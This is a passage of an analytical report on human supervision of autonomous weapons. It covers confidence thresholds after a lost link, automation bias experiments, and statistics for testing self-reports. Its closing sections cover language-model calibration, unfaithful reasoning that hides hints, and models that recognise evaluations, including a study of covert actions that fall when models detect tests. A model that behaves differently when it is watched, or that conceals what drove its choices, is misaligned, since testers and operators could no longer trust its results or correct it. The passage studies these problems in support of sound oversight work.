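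Newer monitors intervene less abruptly. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which describes a safety filter for an experimental F-16 called VISTA, notes that some existing monitors take all authority from the pilot or main controller and switch to a preset manoeuvre. A filter can instead change a command just enough to keep it safe, for example by turning a 60-degree bank into a 50-degree one. That helps with steering, but a bomb is either released or not, so a monitor for attacks still has to allow or block them.

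### Fire, ask or abort

Somebody still has to decide how sure the munition should be before it attacks. Suppose a commander values a correct strike at 10 points and a wrong one at −100. Asking an operator costs 2 points in delay and effort, and the operator catches every error. Aborting scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the object is a tank, then

score for firing = 10 × *p* − 100 × (1 − *p*)

score for asking = 10 × *p* − 2

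The munition reports 95 per cent confidence. If that figure is right, firing scores 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 and asking scores 9.5 − 2 = 7.5, so the munition should ask. The table also gives the scores for a true reliability of 85 per cent.

| Option | True reliability 95% | True reliability 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| Ask | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Abort | 0 | 0 |

If jamming then cuts the link, the munition can't request approval, and firing, at 4.5, becomes the best remaining option unless a rule forbids it. The munition's confidence in its target is no higher than it was a minute earlier, when the same software would have requested approval.

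With a link, asking for approval is best whenever the weapon's confidence, *p*, is between 20 and 98 per cent. Without a link, the weapon can't ask, and firing is better than aborting whenever *p* is above 100 ÷ 110, or 90.9 per cent. So if the link is lost when *p* is between 90.9 and 98 per cent, the weapon will attack instead of asking for approval. Designers who simply tell the software to choose the best available option will have built in this behaviour, perhaps without noticing.

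Overconfidence also does far more damage once the link has gone. When a munition that reports 95 per cent confidence is right only 85 per cent of the time, asking the operator lowers its score by only one point, because the operator stops the extra mistakes. Firing without asking lowers the score by eleven points, which makes it worse than doing nothing. The munition can't detect this, because it calculates a score of 4.5 for firing whether it is right 95 or 85 per cent of the time.

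Real operators miss some errors, but asking them can still be worthwhile. At 95 per cent reliability, asking is better than firing as long as the operator catches more than 40 per cent of the wrong targets. An operator who sees only the picture from the damaged camera might not catch that many.

### The case for a fixed rule

A commander could forbid the munition to attack without a link, whatever its confidence. Each time the munition finds a target while cut off, this rule loses 4.5 points if the stated confidence is right and saves 6.5 if true reliability is 85 per cent. If *q* is the probability that true reliability is 85 per cent, firing scores 4.5 − 11 × *q* points on average. The rule therefore gives a better average result than firing when *q* is above 41 per cent.

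A lost link is itself a reason to raise *q*, because an enemy who jams the radio may also have put out decoys or be sending false satellite signals. The munition may therefore no longer be in the conditions in which testers measured its 95 per cent. The rule also does not depend on the confidence score. The munition only has to detect whether its link works, which is much easier than judging its own reliability.

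The result also depends on the points, which people have to choose. If a wrong strike scores −1,000 instead of −100, firing requires a reliability of 99 per cent, and the munition should abort even if its 95 per cent is accurate. Aborting scores 0 only if letting the tank go does no harm. If the tank is about to shell a village and letting it go scores −8, the munition should fire at 85 per cent reliability, because firing scores −6.5. Commanders can't know these values in advance for every target the munition might meet, and a fixed rule applies to all of them alike.

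A more practical objection is that a fixed rule lets an enemy stop every attack with a jammer. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, former US Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work opposes any blanket requirement that people supervise weapons throughout an attack. He argues that such a requirement might lead commanders to use unguided weapons, which could kill more civilians. He gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition finds its own target within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators.

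His example is convincing for weapons that strike seconds after a person has chosen a group of vehicles. It is much less convincing for the tank munition, which may attack ninety minutes after launch. A rule could therefore allow attacks without a link for a short time after the last human approval. With a ten-minute limit, a munition could still finish an attack at 13:20 that an operator approved at 13:15, but it couldn't start searching for another target.

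### Using the same warning to block or permit

A person who receives a warning may use it to prevent an action or to permit one. In the Defense Science Board's scheme, a person in the loop blocks actions outside the design constraints, while a person on the loop may permit them. The Board's diagram applies the same rule to actions outside the operational context, the situation planners had in mind.

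The main argument for denial is that nobody has measured how a weapon performs outside the design envelope in which it was tested. An operator with the tank munition's damaged picture can't tell whether its reliability is 94 per cent or 60, and given the commander's values, only the higher figure justifies an attack. CNAS would require anyone who authorises an attack to have enough information about how the weapon should perform, and such information is scarce outside the envelope. Denial is also easier to apply under pressure, because the operator doesn't have to work out how much an exceeded limit matters.

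The case for permission is that design limits are often cautious and may be wrong for the situation. Suppose engineers tested the munition in winds of up to 15 metres per second, and it now measures a wind of 17. The operator knows from a reconnaissance aircraft that three tanks are alone on an open road and will reach a town in ten minutes. The stronger wind might make the munition miss, but no bystanders are close enough to be hit. Refusing to attack would therefore protect nobody, and the tanks might kill people in the town.

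The operator can justify giving permission here because she has information the munition lacks and understands what could go wrong when it exceeds this limit. She has no such advantage if the warning is that a third of the picture is missing and the munition's camera is her only view of the target. So a warning should show which limit the munition has exceeded and by how much, because a light that shows only "outside envelope" would look the same in both cases.

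The Board's diagram ties denial to being in the loop and permission to being on it, but an operator in either position could allow or stop an attack in strong wind. The difference matters most when the operator does nothing, because an operator on the loop who is looking at another screen has in effect permitted an attack outside the envelope. Designers can avoid this by having the munition lower its own autonomy when it crosses a limit, so that it then needs explicit approval. Without a link, nobody can give that approval, and the munition can only follow the rule that people wrote before launch.

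### What weapons do when cut off

Some older weapons had no communications link. CNAS describes one, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s, which flew to a ship's expected position and, if it found nothing, searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. The US Navy never fired it in combat and later withdrew it.

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, the small search munition from the 2014 roadmap, could search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but according to CNAS the Department of Defense never fielded it because department leaders feared it would attack the wrong targets, especially on longer missions over larger areas. Department policy from 2012 called for weapons to stop or seek an operator's input if they couldn't finish an attack in the intended time. Seeking input requires a data link, which CNAS says would have raised the weapon's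 cost and created new weaknesses.

In a recent test, the US Air Force kept human oversight of weapon release when a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, fired a missile at a digital target (Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*). This oversight depends on a communications link, so it doesn't settle what the aircraft should do under heavy jamming. Testers are also working on limits built into the aircraft. Bailey (2026), in *Lockheed Martin Demonstrates AI Controlled Fighter Intercept*, reports that a programme on the same experimental F-16 tested enhanced safety rules for autonomous flight alongside another supplier's software.

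In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone in the last part of an attack. In October 2024 Reuters reported, citing a Ukrainian official, that Ukrainian forces were using dozens of domestically made systems that let drones reach targets without a pilot steering them. Commonly, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if the link fails. Because a person has chosen the target, US policy would class such a drone as semi-autonomous, like a guided missile.

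Continuing makes sense here, since the drone has only seconds left to fly and the pilot has just seen the target. But the software has to detect if it has started tracking something else, such as a bush or a second vehicle. Public accounts, mostly from manufacturers, officials and soldiers, seldom describe what the drone does when this happens. Both sides also fly drones that trail a long optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect, so the pilot keeps control to the end.

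A boat that loses contact or detects a fault can stop, which an aeroplane can't. Tests of US Navy drone boats in 2025 suggest that stopping isn't always safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that in an exercise off California in May, more than a dozen boats rejected their commands and idled as a fail-safe, which left them adrift and a hazard to other vessels. Anduril, which supplied the software, has said that failures are a normal part of its testing.

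Reuters reported two further accidents that summer. In one, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the towing boat, throwing that boat's captain into the water. In the other, in July, a drone boat stalled during a test, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's side and vaulted over its deck. A source told Reuters that the accidents arose from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' systems and the separate software that steered them. These accounts rely heavily on unnamed people and internal documents, and don't establish what each boat had detected about itself. But even if the stalled boat in July had detected its own fault, the second boat could have avoided it only by receiving a warning that it had stopped, or by detecting it in time to steer around it.

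## Do people supervise better when a machine reports its own limits?

The scores for firing, asking and aborting were based on the assumption that an operator catches every wrong target a munition refers to her. Real operators sometimes rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies (overtrust) and sometimes less (undertrust). A self-report is information a system gives people about its own condition, limits or confidence. It is meant to reduce both errors by helping the operator decide when to rely on the system.

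Automation bias is a form of overtrust in which a person accepts a machine's output despite contrary evidence. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. The tank munition's operator would make the first kind of error if she approved an attack on a "tank" that another aircraft's camera showed to be a bus, and the second if she overlooked a frozen picture because no warning had appeared.

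Trusting automation too much or too little has contributed to accidents. Zacharias and colleagues describe an airliner that touched down halfway along a runway in New York, about 50 knots too fast, probably because of a faulty automatic throttle. The crew apparently weren't watching their speed. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

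### Why supervisors lose track

People who only watch an aircraft get less feedback than those who steer it by hand and see the effect of every control movement, and they have less reason to think about the feedback they do get. Zacharias and colleagues list this, along with complacency and lapses of attention, among the causes of "out-of-the-loop" errors, in which supervisors notice problems late and then take longer to diagnose them. An operator who has watched a munition fly normally for eighty minutes may have to work out where it is and what it is looking for before she can judge a warning about its camera.

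Better machines can make supervision worse. Endsley (2017), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, describes an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to know what is going on and be able to take over as the automation becomes more reliable. If one flight in 200 has a fault, an operator who supervises five flights a week will deal with a real fault about once every forty weeks.

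Automation doesn't always reduce workload either. In studies from the 1980s and 1990s that Zacharias and colleagues summarise, pilots reported that their workload in the critical phases of flight was the same or higher with automation. Switching automation on during a busy period added to the workload, and people found monitoring demanding in itself.

### What a report can add

Zacharias and colleagues show the benefit of combining a person and a machine with an example in which the person identifies objects correctly 90 per cent of the time and the machine 85 per cent. If the two make errors independently, both are wrong 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5 per cent of the time, so the pair could be right 98.5 per cent of the time.

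The operator and the machine together reach that figure only if someone picks the right answer whenever they disagree, which is 22 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question such as "is this a tank?" An operator who always keeps her own answer is right 90 per cent of the time, and always accepting the machine's answer lowers that to 85 per cent.

A self-report can help her choose. Suppose the munition's camera is clear for 80 per cent of identifications and damaged for the rest, and that the munition is right 95 per cent of the time with a clear picture and 45 per cent with a damaged one. Its average is still 85 per cent. The operator has a separate view from a reconnaissance aircraft and is right 90 per cent of the time in both cases. If the munition reports the state of its camera, she can accept its answer when the picture is clear and use her own when it isn't:

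0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 = 94 per cent

If the munition always reports a clear picture, even when the camera is damaged, the person supervising it will accept every answer and be right 85 per cent of the time. She would do better without its advice.

### Pilots in ice

Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, and the right response to ice on the wings can be dangerous if the ice is on the tail. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other also saw continual updates on the aid's confidence.

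Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. Their trust also followed the aid's actual performance more closely. This is some of the best evidence that self-reports help, because the participants were professionals doing a realistic version of their own job.

In an earlier icing experiment, Sarter and other researchers tested what happens when the aid is wrong. They compared status displays, which describe the situation, with command displays, which give the pilot instructions. Both displays helped when their information was accurate, but inaccurate information made pilots perform worse than with no aid, as in the example of the munition that always reports a clear picture. The harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

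The researchers therefore suggested that status displays may be better in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. For the tank munition, "a third of the picture is missing" is a status message and "approve attack" is a command. The status message gives the operator something to check, but she needs time to work out what it means for the attack.

### Robots that report their chances

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested reports a robot gives before starting a task. They recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a partly hidden map. Debris could push the robot off course while it drove itself, and falling into a crater ended the task. Participants could let the robot drive or take over at any time. They began each task with five bonus points and lost a tenth of a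 point for every step they drove by hand, three points for giving up and all five for failing.

Before some tasks, the screen showed the robot's confidence that it would reach its goal, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw an estimate based on 100 simulated attempts, and others saw a report that the software picked at random.

Participants failed significantly less often with real reports than with none. They also gave up more often, perhaps because they could tell from the reports that a task was hard. The effect was modest. Conlon and colleagues put its size at 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, though their test statistic implies about 0.15. The quality of the robot's driving had an effect of 0.35, so a better robot helped more than a report did.

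The reports had little effect on how much people said they trusted the robot. Ratings of its reliability and capability rose slightly, but the rise could have been chance. The researchers suspect that participants were rating the robot's driving rather than its ability to assess itself. Participants' behavior changed more clearly, and they drove by hand more when the report was "bad" or "very bad". The change in behavior is the more important result for operators, because taking over at the right moments matters more than their overall opinion of the machine.

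Participants also tended to follow the reports, accurate or not. They had no independent way to check a report before the task began, and a munition's operator may have none either.

Other experiments gave similar results. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* describes work by Israelsen and others in which people supervised a simulated delivery robot. Those who received reports on both the likely outcome and the quality of the robot's planning completed more deliveries than the other groups. A later study used physical robots, so that participants could see the consequences of success and failure.

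But a report made before a task can soon be out of date. A munition that reported "very good" at noon would have been describing a camera that was still working. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) let a robot reassess itself during the task, as the delivery robot described earlier did. They showed in a small demonstration how a supervisor could use the updates, but didn't compare supervisors with and without them. The experiment with pilots in the icing simulator provides better evidence that updates help.

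### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied a military decision with a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They then usually received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, as the adviser was described to them, and could change their answer. Some descriptions said that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and others said that its testing and training were still under way. The adviser did not report how confident it was in a particular answer.

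Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the share by only 1.7 percentage points. Knowledge and experience of AI mattered more. The predicted share was 20 per cent for people with the least, 25 per cent for people with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a beginner's overconfidence that fades with experience.

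The description also had little effect on the people who most needed help. Participants who got every practice question wrong changed their answers about equally often whether the algorithm was described as extensively tested or still in testing. Those who got every practice question right changed theirs about 20 per cent of the time for the extensively tested algorithm and 16 per cent for the one still in testing.

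These figures measure reliance, and relying on advice is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. The researchers also chose at random whether the advice was right, regardless of the description they gave, so paying attention to the description couldn't help participants make better decisions.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 US Army officer cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds with advice from an algorithm, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. Those percentages are of all such rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes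 to AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, which would make undertrust a much bigger problem than overtrust, but that figure is doubtful. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of those rounds came with an algorithm's advice, which makes about 519 rounds. The analysis covers 516. Kahn and colleagues say they included only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the cadet's first answer, but there should be far fewer of those. The 45 per cent therefore probably includes many cadets who were already right and kept their answer when the algorithm agreed. The result on wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because cadets can switch to the algorithm's answer only if they first disagreed with it.

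Training may explain why the cadets did better, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets answered 77 per cent of practice questions correctly, while the public got 52 per cent right, which is close to chance. The public sample also came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier.

### One operator, twenty weapons

Participants in these experiments dealt with one adviser or one robot at a time. An operator supervising 20 munitions that each send six alerts an hour would receive 120 alerts an hour, or one every 30 seconds. Before the next alert arrived, she would have to find the munition on her map, recall its task, study its picture and decide what to do, which would leave no time for anything else.

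She can fall behind even if she needs less than 30 seconds, because alerts don't arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes *t* seconds to handle, she is busy for a share *u* = *t* ÷ 30 of the time, and an alert waits on average

*u* × *t* ÷ (2 × (1 − *u*)) seconds

before she can start on it.

| Time needed per alert | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 33% | 2.5 seconds |
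| 20 seconds | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 25 seconds | 83% | 63 seconds |
| 28 seconds | 93% | 196 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 100% | Grows without limit |

If a munition dives unless the operator calls it off within 15 seconds, she cannot stop it when its alert waits 20 seconds for her attention. An attack on the munitions themselves would be worse, because a single jammer could make all 20 send alerts at once. If she spent 20 seconds on each, she would not reach the last alert for 380 seconds.

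Many of the alerts may also be false. In the earlier example of a built-in test, 81 per cent of alarms were false. At that rate, 97 of the 120 alerts would be false, so she would have good reason to skim them and might miss the 23 real ones.

The number of alerts depends partly on how small a surprise triggers one. In Conlon and colleagues' method, a robot reassesses itself when an observation is sufficiently improbable under its own predictions. If the threshold is 5 per cent and the predictions are sound, about 5 per cent of observations will cross it by chance. With one observation a second, that is 180 reassessments an hour from a single healthy machine. A threshold of one in 3,600 would reduce them to about one an hour, but the robot would also miss some smaller changes. An operator who assumes that no alert means no problem would then fail to respond to those changes, which is an error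 of omission.

Designers have better options than changing the threshold. The software can send a message only when a reassessment changes the result, combine related alerts, such as "eight munitions in the eastern sector have lost GPS", and list the alerts with the least time left first. Most importantly, a munition can hold its attack until the operator answers. A delayed answer may then cause it to miss a tank, but the delay won't cause it to hit a bus.

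Commanders may be reluctant to accept such delays. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the war against Iran, US Central Command used software called the Maven Smart System to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Commanders can use the time saved to do more checking or to attack more targets. Procedures matter as well as individual judgement. Horowitz and Kahn point out that established practice favoured the automated settings in two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people in 2003.

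### A service record for machines

For systems that learn, the Defense Science Board proposed a training history modelled on a soldier's service record. This history is a kind of self-report that an operator can read before the mission. As an alternative, the Board suggested that people and machines rehearse missions together, so that people learn what to expect.

A training history adds no alerts during an attack and doesn't depend on the machine's estimate of its own confidence. It can also show gaps that a confidence score may miss, such as the tank munition's lack of training over snow.

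But the comparison with soldiers can mislead. A sergeant who has served in three deserts can probably recognise a tank in snow, because people carry much of what they learn from one place to another. Recognition software may not, as the radar experiment with civilian vehicles showed, so people could trust a weapon with a long record more than they should. A soldier's record also covers only one person, while thousands of munitions may share the same software, so one update can make all their records out of date at once.

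The experiments on identifying aircraft come closest to testing the idea, because describing an adviser as having had "extensive testing and training" amounts to giving it a very short service record. The description barely affected the general public, but cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had it, although it did not indicate whether the advice was right. Soldiers may well pay attention to a machine's record, so the record should contain results for particular conditions instead of general praise.

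A service record also can't reveal a fault that begins in flight. The pilots who knew only the icing aid's overall reliability, which is roughly what a service record would provide, did worse than those who also saw its current confidence. Rehearsals could help if trainers include failed cameras and false reports, because the operator would then see what a failing munition looks like more often than once every forty weeks.

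### From the laboratory to combat

The instructor pilots were the participants most like military operators, but they were protecting their own aircraft, and they faced ice rather than an enemy trying to deceive them. The online participants risked only a few bonus points. The cadets will become officers, but they identified drawings of aircraft in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. None of these people sat through an uneventful hour before a warning came, and none supervised twenty weapons at once.

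Participants in some of the experiments could also learn from their mistakes, because they saw the robot fall into a crater or the aircraft stall. But an operator who approves a strike may never find out what the munition hit, so she can't easily learn how far to trust its reports.

The experiments support the general claims that people act differently when a machine reports its limits, that accurate reports can improve their decisions, and that confident but wrong reports can do harm. It is reasonable to expect the same in combat, since soldiers will have less time to check the reports. But the benefit could be much larger or smaller there, and the experiments don't show how many weapons one person can supervise before the benefit disappears.

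Some researchers are preparing more realistic tests. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues introduce a simulation for studying when to shift tasks between people and machines, taking account of workload, fatigue and trust, and they have first data from a pilot study. To test self-reports directly, researchers could have trained operators supervise twenty simulated munitions in two-hour shifts, with rare real faults and some false reports. They would then count how many wrong strikes the operators approved and how many right ones they blocked.

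## Can a weapon's account of itself be trusted?

An operator who supervises twenty munitions can't check everything they report about themselves, so she needs to know beforehand how often such reports are wrong. To find out, testers have to create known problems in the munitions and compare what the munitions report with the truth.

### Counting missed and false warnings

Testers of the tank munition would write down its design envelope in measurable terms, such as winds of up to 15 metres per second, no snow on the ground and at least three-quarters of the picture intact. On some flights they would then deliberately take the munition outside the envelope, by covering part of the lens, sending a false satellite signal or flying over snow, and on others they would keep everything normal. Each flight would have one of four results.

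| | The munition warns | The munition doesn't warn |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the envelope | Correct warning | Missed warning |
| Inside the envelope | False warning | Correct silence |

Testers have to count both missed problems and false alarms, because a munition can avoid the first by always warning and the second by never warning. They also need to set a time limit for warnings, since one that arrives during the final dive is useless.

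Suppose the munition leaves its envelope on 300 flights and warns every time. Its true rate of missed warnings could still be above zero. If the rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no miss in 300 flights would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 per cent. The highest rate that testers can't rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the value of *p* for which

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

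If every trial succeeds, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. Finding the relevant trials takes the most effort. If only 2 per cent of ordinary flights leave the envelope, testers need about 300 ÷ 0.02 = 15,000 ordinary flights to collect 300 that do.

| Rate of missed warnings to rule out | Flights outside the envelope, with no miss | Ordinary flights needed |
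|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 30 | 1,500 |
| 1% | About 300 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 150,000 |

At two hours each, 15,000 flights take 30,000 hours, while 300 flights deliberately flown outside the envelope take 600. A single missed warning would raise the number of flights required outside the envelope from about 300 to 473.

Deliberate trials cover only the conditions that testers thought of. If the 300 flights consist of 30 for each of ten problems, a perfect result rules out a miss rate above 1 per cent for that mixture, but only above 9.5 per cent for any one problem. If an enemy jams every flight, only the figure for jamming matters. Testers also learn less from 30 flights over the same snowfield on the same afternoon than from 30 flights over different snowfields.

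Ordinary flights are still needed to count false warnings. With 14,700 of the 15,000 flights inside the envelope, even a false-warning rate of 1 per cent would make about a third of all warnings false.

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires tests in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, but it sets no maximum rate of missed warnings. In December 2024 the Department added DoD Manual 5000.101, which covers operational and live-fire testing of autonomous systems and systems that use artificial intelligence.

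Some researchers doubt that any testing regime can be sufficient. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, reviewed 45 articles on military autonomy and concluded that nobody can fully assure the reliability of autonomous weapons in operation, because their subsystems interact unpredictably and they meet unexpected situations. They cite one study for this, a model of the reliability of military drones under attack, and more than half of the articles they reviewed are position papers. A stronger reason for doubt is that passing trials, however many, only puts an upper limit on a weapon's failure rate in conditions like those of the trials.

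### Software that changes after its tests

The result of 300 trials applies to the software version used in them. If the munition's recognition software keeps training on footage from its missions, the version in use in June differs from the one that passed in January.

Learning can also make a weapon's estimate of its own performance inaccurate. Suppose engineers calibrated the January version's confidence scores with a correction, and further training then makes the software give higher scores to anything with a turret. The old correction still runs but is wrong for the new scores, so the munition becomes overconfident without any fault that a self-test could find.

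Repeating 300 deliberate flights after each monthly update would take 3,600 flights a year. A cheaper method is regression testing, in which testers run each new version on recordings that earlier versions handled correctly. This reveals lost abilities, but only in recorded conditions, and developers who see the same recordings every month will tend to tune the software to them. Testers can reduce this tuning by keeping some recordings secret and replacing them regularly.

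The 2023 directive requires further testing of any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests, with automated regression tests where feasible. Engineers can do this if they retrain the software at a base and release it a few times a year, but not if a munition changes its own software over the target. It is therefore sensible to stop all learning before take-off. The Defense Science Board proposed logistics as a testbed for software that learns, and a mistake there usually delays a delivery instead of killing someone.

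A weapon's test results can become outdated even if its software is frozen. If an army starts hanging nets over its tanks, a munition that passed its tests before then may perform worse, although its network hasn't changed.

### Forged and corrupted reports

An enemy can gain by corrupting a self-report to make a weapon seem more or less reliable than it is. If the operator reads "camera healthy" from a munition that a false signal has misdirected, she may let it continue, and if she reads "camera failed" from a working one, she may call off a sound attack. The enemy can deceive the sensors, alter the onboard software or forge the message before it reaches her.

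Forgery is the easiest of these to prevent. The munition can attach a digital signature, a code that it calculates from the message and a secret key. If anyone changes the message, the code no longer matches. An enemy could still record a genuine "camera healthy" message at 13:00 and resend it at 13:20, so the signed message has to include the time or a number that increases with each message.

The keys then need protection. Cools and Maathuis, writing about networks of battlefield sensors, point out that it is hard to store private keys securely and to send keys by radio. They add that developers often leave security out of a system's specifications. Whoever finds an unexploded munition also gets its key, so each munition should have a different one.

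A valid signature shows which machine sent a message, but the message may still be false. The munition that a false satellite signal had pushed out of its search area would sign an incorrect position with a genuine key, and so would one whose software an intruder had altered. To catch these cases, designers need a separate monitor with its own sensor, its own key and as little shared software as possible. They also have to decide how operators should treat a missing report. If operators treat it as a warning, an enemy can't hide a fault by blocking reports, but can trigger warnings at will with a jammer.

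The sampling arithmetic doesn't apply to an enemy who searches for weaknesses. In random trials, one false signal in 1,000 might get past the munition's checks. An enemy who finds that signal can send it every time, so a miss rate of 0.1 per cent in trials becomes nearly 100 per cent in combat. Testers also need people who attack the system deliberately. A successful attack reveals a flaw, but how much a failed one shows about the system's security depends on how skilled the attackers were and how long they tried.

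### Can a language model predict its own errors?

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Developers can connect it to other software so that it can act as well as write. In a command system, it might read sensor reports, rank possible targets and draft orders for a group of drones. If it writes "I am 90 per cent sure that this is a command post", it produces that sentence in the same way as any other. Training doesn't guarantee that such statements are right 90 per cent of the time.

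*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, gave some grounds for optimism about models' ability to judge their own knowledge. The researchers asked models to answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The trained models' predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where they were poorly calibrated. A weapon has the same difficulty when it operates in conditions unlike those in which it was tested.

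Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), attribute hallucination partly to grading. Most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so any guess that might be right raises a model's expected score. OpenAI, where some of these researchers worked, published a comparison of two of its models on short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
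|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A buyer who looked only at the share of right answers would choose o4-mini, even though it made almost three times as many mistakes as the more cautious model. The more cautious model answered 48 of every 100 questions, and 26 of those 48 answers were still wrong.

Training a model to reason at length before answering doesn't necessarily help it abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that had no answer, lacked necessary information or rested on a false assumption. Training for reasoning made models 24 per cent worse, on average, at declining such questions. A weapon would face an equivalent question if asked to identify the vehicle in a picture too damaged to show one.

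In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. The models were overconfident, though most predicted success better than chance. On tasks with many steps, which are closer to military planning, several became more overconfident as they went along, even though evidence of how the task was going should have corrected them.

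### Can it report what is happening inside it?

A model needs a different ability to explain why it chose a target, because the explanation should describe the process that led to the choice. Experimenters can test this ability by changing something inside the model and checking whether the model reports the change.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether language models can detect changes to their own internal activity. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model's network, then added that pattern while the model was working on something unrelated. He asked the model whether it detected an inserted thought and what the thought was about. Under the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. False reports were rare. A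 fault detector with the same rates would seldom raise a false alarm, but it would miss about four faults in five.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested models' written reasoning without examining the network's internals. They added hints to questions, such as a note giving the supposed answer, and picked out cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. In a command system, a planted message could change a recommendation in the same way, and the written reasons might refer only to radar and pictures.

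Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages may no longer hold. But these figures show why a buyer would have to test the accuracy of each model's self-reports separately, because a fluent explanation looks the same whether or not it is accurate.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sets of tests and real conversations. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, separated tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

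This matters if a model acts differently when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied "covert actions", such as withholding or distorting information that a user should have. They trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about rules against them. Across 26 kinds of test, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent.

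However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. The researchers altered that reasoning and found that awareness of a test reduced covert actions, while unawareness increased them. They therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

A simple model shows the effect on the earlier arithmetic. Suppose a language model never fails when it recognises a test, and otherwise fails as often as it would in use. Then

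failure rate in tests = (1 − share of tests recognised) × failure rate in use

If the model recognises 80 per cent of tests, 300 trials without a failure still rule out test failure rates above 1 per cent. But the failure rate in use could be as high as 5 per cent (0.01 ÷ 0.2), because only a fifth of the trials show how the model acts when it doesn't recognise a test. If it recognises every test, the trials set no limit on the failure rate in use, and more trials of the same kind don't help.

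All of this can happen without a hidden plan, because a model's training text includes many descriptions of tests and of how systems ought to behave in them. Simpler software has a related weakness, as in the experiment where a radar network learned which vehicles stood on which ground and did badly elsewhere.

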